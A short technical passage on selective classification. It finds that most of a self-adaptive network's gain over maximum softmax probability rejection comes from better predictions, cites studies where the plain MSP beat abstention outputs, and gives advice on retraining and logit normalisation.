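Much of the improvement over the MSP comes from better predictions. At 95% coverage, the self-adaptive network gives wrong answers to 3.20% of all inputs, compared with 4.32% for the ordinary network with the MSP. The difference is 1.12 percentage points, but the networks already differ by 0.74 points at full coverage, when neither rejects any inputs. Better rejection accounts for only about a third of the gain at 95% coverage and about a seventh at 90%.

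Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that the special outputs may not be the best way to use such networks. Cattelan and Silva report that Feng's team took classifiers trained with some of the leading methods of this kind and got better selective classification from the plain MSP than from the abstention output. Rabanser also scored SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training by their MSP.

Anyone who retrains a classifier for abstention should therefore compare its special output with its MSP, and also try the fixed corrections on the new logits. If label smoothing caused the problem, retraining without it fixes it more directly, but normalising the existing logits takes far less compute.
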